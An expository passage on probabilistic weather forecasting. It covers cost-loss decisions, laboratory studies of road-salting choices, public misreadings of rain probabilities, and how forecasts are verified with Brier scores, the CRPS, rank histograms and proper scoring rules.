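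Here p is a quantile of the model climate, so nine-tenths of the climate runs fall below the value at p = 0.9, and F(p) is the share of today's members below the value at p. The index is 0 if today's members have the same distribution as the climate runs, and 1 if they all exceed every climate run. The square root gives more weight to both ends of the distribution.

Because the index reduces a whole distribution to a single number, it can understate a small chance of an extreme, as two invented forecasts show. In the first, 45 of 50 members are spread like the climate and five lie beyond anything in it, so F(p) = 0.9p and the index is 0.1. In the second, all 50 members sit at the climate's 60th percentile, a slightly wet day, and the index is about 0.13. A reader who looked only for high values would pay more attention to the slightly wet day than to a one-in-ten chance of a record. ECMWF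 therefore also publishes an index called Shift of Tails, which compares only the extreme end of the forecast with the extreme end of the climate.

The traditional cone that the US National Hurricane Center draws ahead of a hurricane is based on past forecast errors, although it looks like a summary of many tracks. Forecasters draw a circle around each predicted position of the storm's centre, large enough to have contained two-thirds of their errors over the previous five years, and join the circles. The cone is therefore equally wide for predictable and unpredictable storms in the same season. At any given lead time, the storm's centre should fall outside its circle about one time in three. The cone does not show wind, rain or the height of the sea, all of which can kill people far outside it.

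The World Meteorological Organization's *Beyond the Cone* (2026) describes efforts by the WMO and national weather services to make more use of probabilities for tropical cyclones. It starts with Typhoon Haiyan, which killed more than 6,000 people in the Philippines in 2013. Forecasters could indicate the likely path and intensity but struggled to turn these into clear guidance for people on the coast.

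### Two towns and one flood

All these reports treat one place, one variable or one storm at a time, and many decisions depend on several together. Suppose that two towns each have a 40 per cent chance of flooding. If a and b are the two probabilities, the chance that both towns flood can be anything between

max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b)

which here means between 0 and 40 per cent. If rain falls on one town only when the storm goes north and on the other only when it goes south, they never flood together. If they share a river, they may always flood together. If the two floods were independent, the chance would be 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent, but there is rarely a reason to assume that of neighbouring towns. The chance that at least one of them floods ranges from 40 to 80 per cent, and is highest when the chance of both is lowest.

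Every ensemble member is a complete forecast for both towns, so a forecaster can estimate the chance that both flood by counting the members in which they do. Statisticians call this a joint probability, and they call the separate figures for each town marginal probabilities. A forecaster can calculate both kinds from the members, but can't calculate the joint probability from the two marginal ones alone.

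Services do calculate some joint probabilities, such as Persson's example of heavy rain combined with gale-force winds. But the designers of a forecast product have to choose its places, thresholds, periods and combinations in advance, often months before the storm that makes a different combination important. They can also choose only from what the model simulates. A weather model has no roads, bridges or power lines. If the danger is that a flood will cut the only road to a hospital, no member contains that event, so it can't appear in a summary of the members.

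### When to act on a probability

The standard account of how a reader should use a probability is the cost-loss model. Protection costs C whatever the weather does. Without protection, the reader loses L if the event happens and nothing otherwise. If the event has probability p, the expected loss without protection is pL, so on average protection is cheaper when

pL > C, or p > C/L

If protection costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100, the reader should protect whenever the probability of the event exceeds 10 per cent. At 20 per cent, the expected loss without protection is 20, twice the cost of protecting. Over 100 days with that forecast, a reader who always protects pays 1,000, and one who never does loses about 2,000. Protection will turn out to have been unnecessary on about 80 of those days, which may look like a string of bad forecasts to anyone who expects it to be needed each time.

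The rule assumes that protection prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only part, L should be the part prevented. The rule also assumes that the reader cares only about the average cost. Without protection, the loss in this example has a standard deviation of 40 (the variance is L²p(1 − p)), while a reader who protects knows exactly what the day will cost. Someone who could not survive a loss of 100 may sensibly protect at a probability well below 10 per cent.

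The two towns show why the choice of report matters. Suppose a county owns enough pumps for one town. It can hire a second set for 10, and it loses 100 if both towns flood and it has only one set. It should hire the pumps if the probability that both towns flood is above 10 per cent. If a report says only that each town has a 40 per cent chance of flooding, the chance that both flood could be anywhere from 0 to 40 per cent. The county therefore can't tell from those two figures whether to hire the pumps, even if both are perfectly accurate.

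David Richardson used the cost-loss model to measure how much a forecast system is worth to a given reader. His measure, the potential economic value, is

V = (E₀ − E) / (E₀ − E₁)

E is the reader's total expense when using the forecasts. E₀ is the expense of a reader who knows only how often the event happens, and so either always protects against it or never does, whichever is cheaper. E₁ is the expense of a reader who has perfect forecasts and protects only when the event is coming. V is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for forecasts that save nothing compared with E₀, and negative for forecasts that raise the reader's expense above E₀.

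In an invented example, floods occur on 50 of 1,000 days. A single run predicts a flood on 50 days and is right on 25 of them. An ensemble gives a flood probability of at least 10 per cent on 150 days, and floods occur on 40 of them. On 32 of those 150 days the probability is at least 50 per cent, and floods occur on 20 of the 32. Two readers each lose 100 if a flood comes when they are unprotected, but protection costs one of them 10 and the other 50.

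| What the reader does | Total expense if protection costs 10 | Total expense if protection costs 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Never protects | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Follows the single run | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| Protects at 10% or more | 2,500 | 8,500 |
| Protects at 50% or more | 3,320 | 4,600 |
| Has perfect forecasts | 500 | 2,500 |

For the first reader, the single run has a value of 0.44 and the ensemble has a value of 0.56 at a threshold of 10 per cent. For the second reader, the single run has no value and the ensemble has a value of 0.16 at a threshold of 50 per cent. At the first reader's threshold, the ensemble would be much worse for the second reader than no forecast. Probabilities let each reader choose the mix of missed floods and false alarms that suits their costs, whereas a single run gives everyone the same mix.

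The value is "potential" because it depends on readers choosing the right threshold and keeping to it. Whether people do this is a question for psychologists and economists.

### Experiments with road salt

Roulston, Bolton and colleagues (2006) turned the cost-loss model into a game in *A Laboratory Study of the Benefits of Including Uncertainty Information*. Fifty-one students at Pennsylvania State University each ran an imaginary road maintenance company. Every night they saw a forecast of the minimum temperature and decided whether to salt the roads for 1,000 tokens. If they didn't and the temperature fell below freezing, they paid a penalty that varied from 2,000 tokens on Saturday to 10,000 on Wednesday, so the probability of freezing above which salting was worthwhile varied from 50 to 10 per cent. A game lasted 30 nights, and everyone played three. Afterwards the students received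 real money for one randomly chosen game, at a dollar per 1,000 tokens.

Seventeen students saw only the temperature forecast and knew that its error averaged about 2 °F. Another 19 also saw each night's standard error, and the remaining 15 saw both the standard error and the probability of freezing. The researchers judged each decision by its expected profit at the moment the student made it, which removes luck from the score. Expected profit averaged 14,180 tokens per game for the first group, 15,590 for the second and 15,840 for the third. The two groups with more information also took less risk, and the variance of their profit was about 30 per cent lower.

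The probability of freezing is the only forecast number used in the cost-loss rule, yet the students who had it did not do significantly better than those with the standard error alone. The three groups also made almost the same actual profits (14,530, 14,530 and 14,690 tokens), because luck over the 90 nights hid an improvement of about 10 per cent in the quality of the decisions. A road manager who switched to probability forecasts might wait years to notice the benefit in the accounts. The forecasts were also artificial and perfectly reliable, unlike real ones.

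Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) studied the effect of bad forecasts in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, and LeClerc's dissertation describes three such experiments in detail. In the first, 304 students at the University of Washington made 120 salting decisions each. Salt cost $1,000 in game money and an untreated freeze cost $6,000, so salting was the better choice when the chance of freezing was above 17 per cent. Some students saw only a temperature. Others also saw the chance of freezing, either as a percentage or as a number of days out of 100. A fourth group saw the temperature and a recommendation from a "decision support aid" that applied the 17 per cent rule without explaining it. The forecast error averaged 3.3 °F for half the game and twice that for the other half.

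LeClerc measured how far each group's decisions fell short of the best possible ones. Among students who saw the more accurate forecasts first, the shortfall per decision was $330 with the temperature alone, $223 with the percentage and $205 with the number of days. Everyone's decisions got worse when the forecasts did, but less so for the students who had probabilities, who also trusted the forecasts more. Among students who saw the less accurate forecasts first, the advantage of probabilities disappeared, and their decisions remained worse even after the forecasts improved. So the benefit of probabilities seems to depend partly on a good first experience with the forecasts.

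The group with the recommendations could have played perfectly by following them, but its shortfall was $293, not significantly smaller than with the temperature alone. LeClerc suspected that the students distrusted advice they could not check. In a second experiment, with 169 students, he therefore explained to some how the aid calculated its advice and to others why following it would pay in the long run. Neither explanation significantly improved the expected results or the students' trust. The advice did modestly reduce errors on nights close to the threshold.

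In a third experiment, 178 students saw either a temperature alone or a temperature with both advice and a probability, and the second group did better. No group saw a probability without advice, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. A conference abstract on this research, *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making*, reports that advice added nothing beyond the probabilities.

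Seeing probabilities did not lead the students to apply the cost-loss rule. When the chance of freezing was just above the rule's threshold of 17 per cent, students who saw percentages left the roads unsalted 65 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for those who saw only a temperature. Students who named their own percentage threshold put it at about 31 per cent on average. Only two of the 155 students who had seen a probability in some form mentioned comparing the cost of salt with the penalty. On nights close to the rule's threshold, the probabilities helped mostly by preventing unnecessary salting. They helped more with the less accurate forecasts, when the chance of freezing was always at least 26 per cent and salting was always the right choice. On a matched set of those nights, students with probabilities salted 72 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for students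 without them, including those who had advice.

The students' reluctance to salt at low risks may come partly from the way LeClerc paid them. They earned a real dollar for every $1,000 of game money above a final balance of $24,000, which is what someone who salted every night would have left. Students who always salted therefore earned no real money, the same as those who gambled and finished below $24,000. All three groups in the third experiment, including the two that had both advice and probabilities, would have ended with more game money on average if they had salted every night.

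### What the wider research found

In *Research Guided Recommendations for Communicating Uncertainty and Probabilities*, Ripberger, Bell and colleagues (2020) identified 327 relevant studies for a review they intended to keep updating. Nearly all the studies that compared forecasts with and without probabilities found that people decided better, understood more or had more trust when they saw probabilities. The journal version, *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts*, adds that the benefit depends on presenting the probabilities suitably.

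The reviewers' most practical advice is to put a number next to any verbal expression of probability, because people interpret the words differently. Someone who takes a "slight chance" of showers to mean 1 to 5 per cent may take a slight chance of a hurricane to mean 10 to 15 per cent. The reviewers also found little research on how different kinds of people interpret probabilities, and noted that experiments with numerical formats rarely used representative samples of the US population.

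The Met Office reached a similar view after its own review. *Communicating Probability Forecasts* (Mylne, 2023), an internal paper, concludes that most people will benefit from probabilities. A version for a scientific journal followed in 2026, and *Why probability is the key to future weather forecasts*, the Met Office announcement that accompanied it, says the work brings together 25 years of research. Ken Mylne is the Met Office's specialist in the use of ensembles, so he is hardly a neutral judge of whether they should reach the public, but the studies he cites were not all small or confined to students.

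The largest study was the Weather Game, an online game in which more than 8,000 players used forecasts of rain and temperature to choose when and where to sell imaginary ice cream. Players who saw a probability of rain scored better on average than those who did not. Those who saw only a weather symbol considerably overestimated the chance of rain. A numerical probability worked better than a symbol or a rating of high, medium or low that carried the same information.

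In an earlier experiment by Mark Roulston and Todd Kaplan, students chose which of two temperature events was more likely. They were right 68.5 per cent of the time with a single-value forecast and 85.2 per cent with ranges added. Most of the gain came from questions they could not answer well without the ranges. In a later study with a similar design, students who had only single values did slightly better on the questions that did not require ranges, so the extra information may have confused a few people.

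In 2014 a research company called Navigator tested possible designs for the Met Office with four focus groups and 60 individual interviewees. Participants liked a weather symbol with "chance of" and a percentage, but plume graphs confused them. A plume shows far more of the ensemble than a percentage does, so the forms that keep the most information may also be the hardest for the public to read. Ripberger and colleagues' review found a few studies in which displays of the individual runs made people more aware of unlikely outcomes but could distract them from the most likely one.

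### A 30 per cent chance of what?

Readers can be comfortable with a percentage and still misunderstand what it refers to. In 2005 Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked people in five cities what a 30 per cent chance of rain tomorrow meant. The standard answer is that it will rain on 30 per cent of days with such a forecast. A majority chose this answer only in New York. Many people in the European cities thought it would rain for 30 per cent of the time, and others thought it would rain over 30 per cent of the area. Ripberger and colleagues cite four further studies in which a majority or a substantial share of people could not give the standard answer.

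They also cite a reply by Marie Juanchich and Miroslav Sirota, who thought the standard answer was simply worded too awkwardly. When the options included the statement that 30 per cent of simulations predict rain in the area, the vast majority chose correctly. That is encouraging for ensembles, because the statement describes how forecasters get the raw number. The statement is no longer literally true after post-processing, which can produce a 0.8 per cent probability of freezing even when all 50 members are above freezing.

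The misreading can affect decisions. Someone who thinks that 30 per cent means rain for a third of the day believes that rain is certain. A builder who postpones concrete pours only when the chance of rain is at least 50 per cent would then mistakenly postpone at 30 per cent. People can also misread when an event is likely to happen. In two studies, people who heard that an event might happen at some point in a week thought it more likely near the end of the week, although the forecast gave no reason to think so.

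People can misread the hurricane cone in a similar way, taking its edge as the limit of the danger or its widening as a sign that the storm will grow. Both readings are natural for anyone who doesn't know that the cone is based on past errors in forecasting the position of the storm's centre. A better explanation may help, but it has to reach people who look at the map for only a few seconds.

People probably learn what probability forecasts mean more from experience than from definitions. Persson remembers that the keenest supporter of probability forecasts at ECMWF in 1992 was the chef in the staff restaurant. He commuted by car from Basingstoke to Reading and listened to the local radio station's probabilities of slippery roads. Over the years he had learned what the numbers meant for his own journey. This kind of learning is possible with daily road conditions, because the driver finds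 out every morning what happened, but not with a once-in-a-lifetime flood.

### Grand Forks, 1997

After a winter of heavy snow, the US National Weather Service forecast that the Red River at Grand Forks, North Dakota, would rise to 49 feet in the spring of 1997. The city's levees could hold back about 51 feet. In April the river reached 54 feet and flooded the city. Most of its roughly 50,000 people had to leave their homes, and the flood caused billions of dollars in damage.

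The forecast was five feet too low, which was not unusual. Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) puts the margin of error of the service's past flood forecasts at about nine feet either way, and the implied chance that the river would overtop the levees at about 35 per cent. The forecasters did not publicise the margin, because they feared that people would lose confidence in the forecast. The forecast was two feet below the top of the levees, and many residents and officials took it as an upper limit.

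Under the cost-loss rule, the missing margin of error would have justified more precautions. A forecast of exactly 49 feet gives no reason to spend anything beyond the existing defences. At a 35 per cent probability of flooding, buying flood insurance or moving belongings upstairs is worthwhile for a homeowner if it costs less than about a third of the loss it would prevent, and the same test applies to the city raising its levees. For most people, the cheaper precautions would easily have met that test.

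The fear of losing the public's confidence was probably misplaced. Persson describes a storm that approached Britain in December 2011. The forecasts changed drastically from one run to the next, and one run contained no storm. The BBC's forecasters explained on air how uncertain the situation was and gave no definite forecast until the last moment. By his account, they impressed both the public and the government. This is one insider's recollection, but it agrees with LeClerc's finding that students trusted forecasts more when they came with probabilities.

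Grand Forks might not have acted on a figure of 35 per cent. When Hurricane Ike approached the US Gulf Coast in 2008, 40 per cent of people under mandatory evacuation orders did not comply, even though officials warned that those who stayed faced "certain death". The Grand Forks flood also doesn't prove that 35 per cent was the right probability, because the river could have risen to 54 feet whether the true chance was 5 per cent or 80 per cent.

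## How can a probability forecast be checked?

A single outcome can refute a probability forecast only if the forecast was 0 or 100 per cent. A forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance of rain on each of ten days expects about three of them to be dry, so neither a wet day nor a dry one proves the number wrong. Dirkson and Buehner (2025) describe the problem formally in *Are We Misdiagnosing Ensemble Forecast Reliability?* On each occasion the weather has a true probability distribution and the forecaster states one, and the forecasts are perfect if the two always match. But the atmosphere produces only one value each time, which is not enough to work out the true distribution.

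Forecasters have to judge many forecasts together. If rain falls on about 70 of the 100 days that had a 70 per cent forecast, the forecast probability seems right. Chance alone gives that count a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.7 × 0.3), or 4.6 days, so anything from about 61 to 79 wet days is compatible with a correct forecast. With only ten such days, anything from four to ten wet days is compatible, so the check rules out very little.

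### Reliability is not enough

A probability forecast is reliable, or calibrated, if the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) points out that reliability is easy to achieve if the forecasts don't also have to be informative. For example, if rain falls in a town on 300 of 1,000 days, a forecaster who says "30 per cent" every morning is perfectly reliable, but those forecasts can't help a builder decide whether to pour concrete on Tuesday or Wednesday.

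A more careful forecaster says 10 per cent on 600 of the days, and rain falls on 60 of them. The forecaster says 60 per cent on the other 400 days, and rain falls on 240. These forecasts are just as reliable, and they also discriminate, meaning that they differ on average between wet and dry days. This property is usually called resolution in the technical literature.

An overconfident colleague sorts the days in the same way, but says 0 per cent instead of 10 and 80 per cent instead of 60. These forecasts are sharper, because they are closer to certainty, but no longer reliable. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so anyone can increase it by exaggerating. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, therefore recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

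### The Brier score

When Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau published *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), meteorologists had been arguing about how to grade forecasts for more than half a century. The score that now has his name is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome:

B = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability in forecast i, and xᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Perfect forecasts score 0, and a forecaster who is certain and wrong every time scores 1.

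*A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (Murphy, 1973) splits the average score into three parts. Group the N forecasts by the probability stated. If nₖ forecasts gave the probability pₖ, the event followed a share oₖ of them, and its overall frequency was ō, then

B = Σ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − oₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

The first sum measures unreliability and should be small, while the second measures discrimination and should be large. The last part is the uncertainty in the base rate, or how hard the event would be to predict for someone who knew only its overall frequency.

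| Forecaster | Says on 600 days / on 400 days | Unreliability | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 30% / 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.210 |
| Careful | 10% / 60% | 0 | 0.060 | 0.150 |
| Overconfident | 0% / 80% | 0.022 | 0.060 | 0.172 |

Base-rate uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for all three forecasters. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* offers an easier way to interpret the other two parts. Replacing each of the overconfident forecaster's probabilities with the frequency with which the event followed changes 0 per cent to 10 and 80 to 60, and improves the score from 0.172 to 0.150. The difference of 0.022 is the penalty for unreliability. The gap between 0.150 and the constant forecaster's 0.210 is the benefit of discrimination.

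According to Zhu and Ebert, two verification specialists, such a correction can in principle always make forecasts reliable, but it cannot improve their discrimination. The constant forecaster has nothing to correct. Someone who forecast a 100 per cent chance of rain before every dry day and 0 per cent before every wet one would get the worst possible Brier score, but a reader who noticed the pattern could make the forecasts perfect by reversing them.

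Comparing Brier scores between places is misleading because base-rate uncertainty varies. In a desert where it rains on 1 per cent of days, a forecaster who always forecasts a 1 per cent chance of rain scores 0.0099, far better than the careful forecaster's 0.150, without using any information specific to the day.

With a small archive, the split also overestimates how good the forecasts could become after correction, as *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* describes. For example, if every stated probability occurs only once, the observed frequency after each is either 0 or 1, and the formula gives the forecaster a perfect score for discrimination.

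### Why an honest forecaster scores best

Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability of rain is q but announces p. The score will be (1 − p)² if it rains and p² if it doesn't, so the forecaster expects

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The announcement affects only (p − q)², so the expected score is best only when p = q. Meteorologists use "hedging" to mean announcing something other than what one believes. A score is proper if forecasters can't improve their expected score by hedging.

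Some reasonable-looking scores fail this test. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, give the example of the average absolute difference between p and x. A forecaster who believes there is a 70 per cent chance of rain expects a score of 0.42 for saying so and a better score, 0.30, for saying that rain is certain. Anyone who thinks rain is more likely than not therefore gets the best expected score by claiming to be certain of it. Under the Brier score, the same claim worsens this forecaster's expected score from 0.21 to 0.30.

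The Brier score is proper, but it is not sensitive to rare events. If an event has a true probability of 1 per cent, a forecaster who always says 0 has an expected score of 0.0100, compared with 0.0099 for one who gives the correct probability. The logarithmic score, which is also proper, is minus the logarithm of the forecast probability of what happened. It becomes infinite if an event happens after a forecast of 0 per cent. That may be too harsh on a raw ensemble of 50 members, which often gives rare events a probability of zero.

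### Scoring a whole distribution

Temperature and rainfall can take many values, so a forecast of them contains a probability for every threshold. The CRPS, which ECMWF uses to train its learned ensemble, adds up the Brier scores for all of these thresholds:

CRPS = ∫ [F(z) − 1(y ≤ z)]² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the value will be no higher than z, and 1(y ≤ z) is 1 if the observed value y was no higher than z and 0 otherwise. For an ensemble with members x₁ to x_M, the integral becomes

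CRPS = (1/M) Σᵢ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2M²)) Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

Suppose three members forecast 18, 20 and 24 °C, and the actual temperature is 21 °C. The members miss by 3, 1 and 3 degrees, an average of 7/3. The distances between members are 2, 4 and 6 degrees. The double sum counts each distance twice, which gives 24, and dividing by 2 × 3² gives 4/3. The CRPS is 7/3 − 4/3 = 1 °C.

The integral also shows how much each temperature range adds to the score. For thresholds between 18 and 20 °C, the ensemble gives a probability of 1/3 that the temperature will be at or below the threshold, and the right answer is 0. This range contributes 2 × (1/3)², or 2/9. From 20 to 21 °C, the ensemble gives 2/3 and the right answer is still 0, so the range contributes 1 × (2/3)², or 4/9. From 21 to 24 °C, the ensemble still gives 2/3 but the right answer is 1, so the range contributes 3 × (1/3)², or 3/9. The total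 is again 1.

The CRPS has the same unit as the forecast quantity, and for a single-valued forecast it equals the size of the error. Forecasters can therefore use it to compare an ensemble directly with a single run. But *A Hydrologist's guide to the CRPS* (Ruparell, Hunt and colleagues, 2025) describes it as still unintuitive for many users.

The ensemble formula also favours large ensembles. If the members and the outcome are independent draws from the same distribution, the expected CRPS is (1 + 1/M) times that of an unlimited ensemble. Going from four members to 90 therefore improves it by 19 per cent, even though the distribution is the same. Fahad and Singh (2026), in *Dynamical-Model-Informed Stochastic Flow Matching for Global Probabilistic Subseasonal Forecasting*, used machine learning to turn a four-member forecast for the next four weeks into a 90-member one. For rainfall, the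 CRPS of the 90 members was 32.2 per cent better than that of the original four. To allow for ensemble size, they also scored only four of the generated members, and the improvement was 22.0 per cent. They add that this comparison still has some bias, because the effect of ensemble size depends on each ensemble's spread.

A statistician who fits a correction to an ensemble forecast by minimising its continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) has to test the correction on data not used in the fitting. Lakatos (2026), in *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts*, held out 30 per cent of a set of German weather stations to test corrections. Most corrections improved on the raw ensemble, but no method was best for every variable, group of stations and measure of quality.

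### Better than what?

A skill score compares a forecaster with a simple reference:

skill = 1 − B / B_ref

Skill is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for forecasts no better than the reference, and negative for worse ones. The usual reference is climatology, which here means always forecasting the event's long-run frequency. Against that reference, the careful forecaster in the rainy town has a skill of 1 − 0.150/0.210, or 0.29, and the overconfident one has a skill of 0.18. Another common reference is persistence, a forecast that tomorrow will be like today.

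A forecaster's skill score depends heavily on the reference forecast used for comparison. In a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, someone who always gives a 50 per cent chance of rain gets a Brier score of 0.25. Someone who picks 30 per cent of days at random, forecasts certain rain on those days and forecasts certain dry weather on the rest would score 0.42 on average. Neither knows anything about the next day's weather, but with the random guesser as the reference, the person who always says 50 per cent has a skill score of 0.40.

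Jolliffe and Stephenson prove that no proper score of the usual kind, an average over separate forecasts, can give every constant forecast the same expected score, because a proper score must reward someone who knows only the base rate most for stating it. Jolliffe and Stephenson suggest requiring a forecaster to beat the best forecast that anyone could make without skill. Alternatively, they suggest dropping the word "skill" and just comparing the scores of competing systems.

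### Pictures of reliability

Weather services also use diagrams, because a forecaster can't work out from a score alone what to fix. A reliability diagram has the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. The points for reliable forecasts lie on the diagonal. The overconfident forecaster's points would be at (0, 10) and (80, 60), above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right.

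Small ensembles produce the same pattern even if their members are fair draws. Suppose the true chance of rain is 30 per cent every day. In a ten-member ensemble, five members will sometimes show rain by luck, making the raw forecast 50 per cent, but it will still rain on only 30 per cent of those days.

A rank histogram checks an ensemble by counting where observed values fall among its members. For each forecast, a meteorologist sorts the members from lowest to highest and notes the position of the observed value. With 50 members, there are 51 possible positions, including below all of them and above all of them. If the real atmosphere behaves like one more member, every position is equally likely, and over many forecasts the histogram is flat. The observation should fall outside the whole ensemble in 2 of 51 cases, or about 4 per cent. If it falls outside much more often, the histogram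 is U-shaped, which forecasters usually take as a sign of too little spread. A dome shape suggests too much spread, and a slope suggests a bias towards high or low values.

The third common check compares spread with error. If the truth behaves like one more member, then on average

(error of the ensemble mean)² = ((n + 1)/n) × ensemble variance

where n is the number of members. With 50 members, the average squared error should be 2 per cent larger than the average variance. Before making the comparison, forecasters need to allow for errors in the observations and for any constant bias, since both add to the apparent error of the forecast.

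### How a flat histogram can mislead

*Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (Hamill, 2001) warned that unreliable ensembles can produce flat histograms too. Gneiting and colleagues turned Hamill's example into a simulation with 10,000 forecasts. Each outcome comes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a centre that changes from case to case. A chief forecaster knows the centre but assigns each forecast to one of three students at random. One student always places the centre half a unit too high, another half a unit too low, and the third places it correctly but uses a standard deviation of 1.3.

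All of these forecasts are wrong. Outcomes fall too often in the lower part of the first student's forecasts, in the upper part of the second's and in the middle of the third's. The errors almost cancel in the combined histogram, whose cumulative frequencies differ from those of a perfectly flat histogram by at most 0.0032. A forecaster who ignores the centre and always forecasts the long-run distribution also gets a flat histogram.

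The CRPS does distinguish between these forecasters. Its expected value is 0.56 for the one who gives the correct distribution each time, 0.61 for the three students and 0.80 for the one who always gives the long-run distribution. But without a better forecaster for comparison, nobody would know that 0.61 could be improved.

Hamill also warned that a U shape can come from a bias that changes with the weather, rather than from too little spread. Hamill added that tests of flatness need cases far enough apart in time and space to be independent, because one badly predicted storm can spoil the forecasts for a whole region over several days, and that histograms for two places can both be flat while the ensemble gets the relationship between them wrong. The county with pumps for only one town would therefore have to check forecasts of both towns flooding at the same time.

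### An ensemble that passes and still fails

Dirkson and Buehner, who work for Canada's environment department, argue that the comparison of spread with error has a similar gap, and that weather services rely on it too much. In their account, an ensemble is reliable if the truth could swap places with any member without changing the statistics. This requires three things. Over a season, the members and the truth must have the same average, they must vary by the same amount, and a member must be as closely correlated with the truth as with another member. If there is no bias in the average and the small effect of ensemble size is left aside, the difference between ensemble variance and squared error is

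(σₓ² − σ_y²) − 2(Cₓₓ − Cₓ_y)

where σₓ² and σ_y² are the variances of a member and of the truth over the season, Cₓₓ is the covariance between two members, and Cₓ_y is the covariance between a member and the truth. The difference is zero if both brackets are zero, but also if the first is exactly twice the second.

In a simulation of 100,000 forecasts with 50 members each, the truth had a variance of 1 and the members had a variance of 4, so the ensemble exaggerated departures from normal. The covariance was 3.3 between members (Cₓₓ) and 1.8 between members and the truth (Cₓ_y). Spread still matched error, because the difference between the variances (3) was twice the difference between the covariances (1.5). The rank histogram was also flat. But when the ensemble mean was far from normal, the truth was usually among the least extreme members.

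A forecast with these numbers is very poor. The truth exceeds 1.64 in 5 per cent of all cases. When the ensemble mean is 2.8, about 92 per cent of the members exceed that threshold, but the truth does so only about 20 per cent of the time. Multiplying the ensemble mean by 0.54 would reduce its typical error from 0.85 to 0.15. An ensemble can therefore pass both tests and still be much less accurate than it would be after a simple correction.

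Another of their examples shows how the tests can lead forecasters to make an ensemble worse. The members again have a variance of 4, but their correlations with each other and with the truth are both 0.9. The ensemble variance is 0.4, the squared error is about 1.0, and the histogram is U-shaped, which is usually diagnosed as too little spread. A forecaster could match the spread to the error and flatten the histogram by adding random noise with a variance of 0.6 to every member. The right correction is to halve every member's departure from normal, which reduces both the ensemble variance and the squared error to 0.1. Both corrections pass the tests, but adding noise leaves the squared error about ten times as large as halving the departures does.

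Dirkson and Buehner found a milder case in Canada's 20-member operational ensemble. They examined two summer months of five-day forecasts of temperature about 800 metres above sea level. In the south-eastern United States the members varied too much, but the second bracket offset this and the spread looked right. After they removed the average bias, the rank histogram was also roughly flat. The ensemble still overestimated the probability of temperatures in the top 5 per cent.

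We can't tell how common the problem is from one region in one summer, and the simulations assume normal distributions. But the objection affects some of the evidence for particular ensemble designs, including Palmer's comparison in favour of singular vectors and the tuning of SPP to the right total spread. Neither is enough to show that the probabilities of extremes were right. Dirkson and Buehner recommend checking the average, the variance and the correlations separately. In their examples, reliability diagrams for several thresholds also revealed the fault.

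### Judging forecasters by their disasters

People outside weather services rarely look at these diagrams. After a disaster, they ask whether the forecast was good. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) collects headlines about missed storms and about economists who had predicted the financial crisis. It also discusses the 2009 earthquake at L'Aquila in Italy, which killed 309 people. A court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison over the failure to warn the public. The country's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

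If people judge forecasts only after disasters, a forecaster can get a perfect Brier score by predicting certain disaster every day, because the false alarms are never counted. The reforecast of the 1987 storm had the same weakness, since it was checked only against a disaster that had happened.

Lerch and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation of 10,000 cases. Each outcome is the sum of a part that a perfect forecaster knows in advance and a larger part that nobody can know. They compared the perfect forecaster with one who always gives the long-run distribution, and with an extremist who adds 2.5 to the perfect forecast. This is a large exaggeration, because the outcomes have a standard deviation of 1.

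| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Long-run distribution | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

When only extreme outcomes are scored, the extremist beats the perfect forecaster, who makes the best possible use of the available information. Very high outcomes usually require luck as well as a high predictable part, so the perfect forecasts tend to be too low in these cases. When the outcome is 2, the perfect forecast is centred on 0.67 on average, while the extremist's is centred on 3.17, which is slightly closer. The reversal disappears when the predictable part is large enough, so the problem is greatest for events that are hard to predict.

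Checking a forecast only after certain outcomes can mislead even when nobody exaggerates. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) uses the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday and asks whether its sales forecast was any good. If the shop asks this only on days when it sells out early, even a calibrated forecast will look too low.

A milder version of the mistake is to count every case but give disasters extra weight. If the true probability is 10 per cent and a disaster counts ten times as much as a quiet day, the forecaster's expected penalty is

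0.9p² + 10 × 0.1 × (1 − p)²

The expected score is smallest at p = 1/1.9, or 53 per cent. The weighting has made the score improper, because the forecaster now does best by stating more than five times the true probability.

People can still examine warnings without creating this incentive, as long as they select cases by what the forecaster said. They might take every day with a disaster probability above 50 per cent and count how many disasters followed. Always predicting disaster would do badly in that test. Lerch and colleagues also describe a threshold-weighted CRPS, which puts a weight w(z) inside the integral:

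∫ w(z) [F(z) − 1(y ≤ z)]² dz

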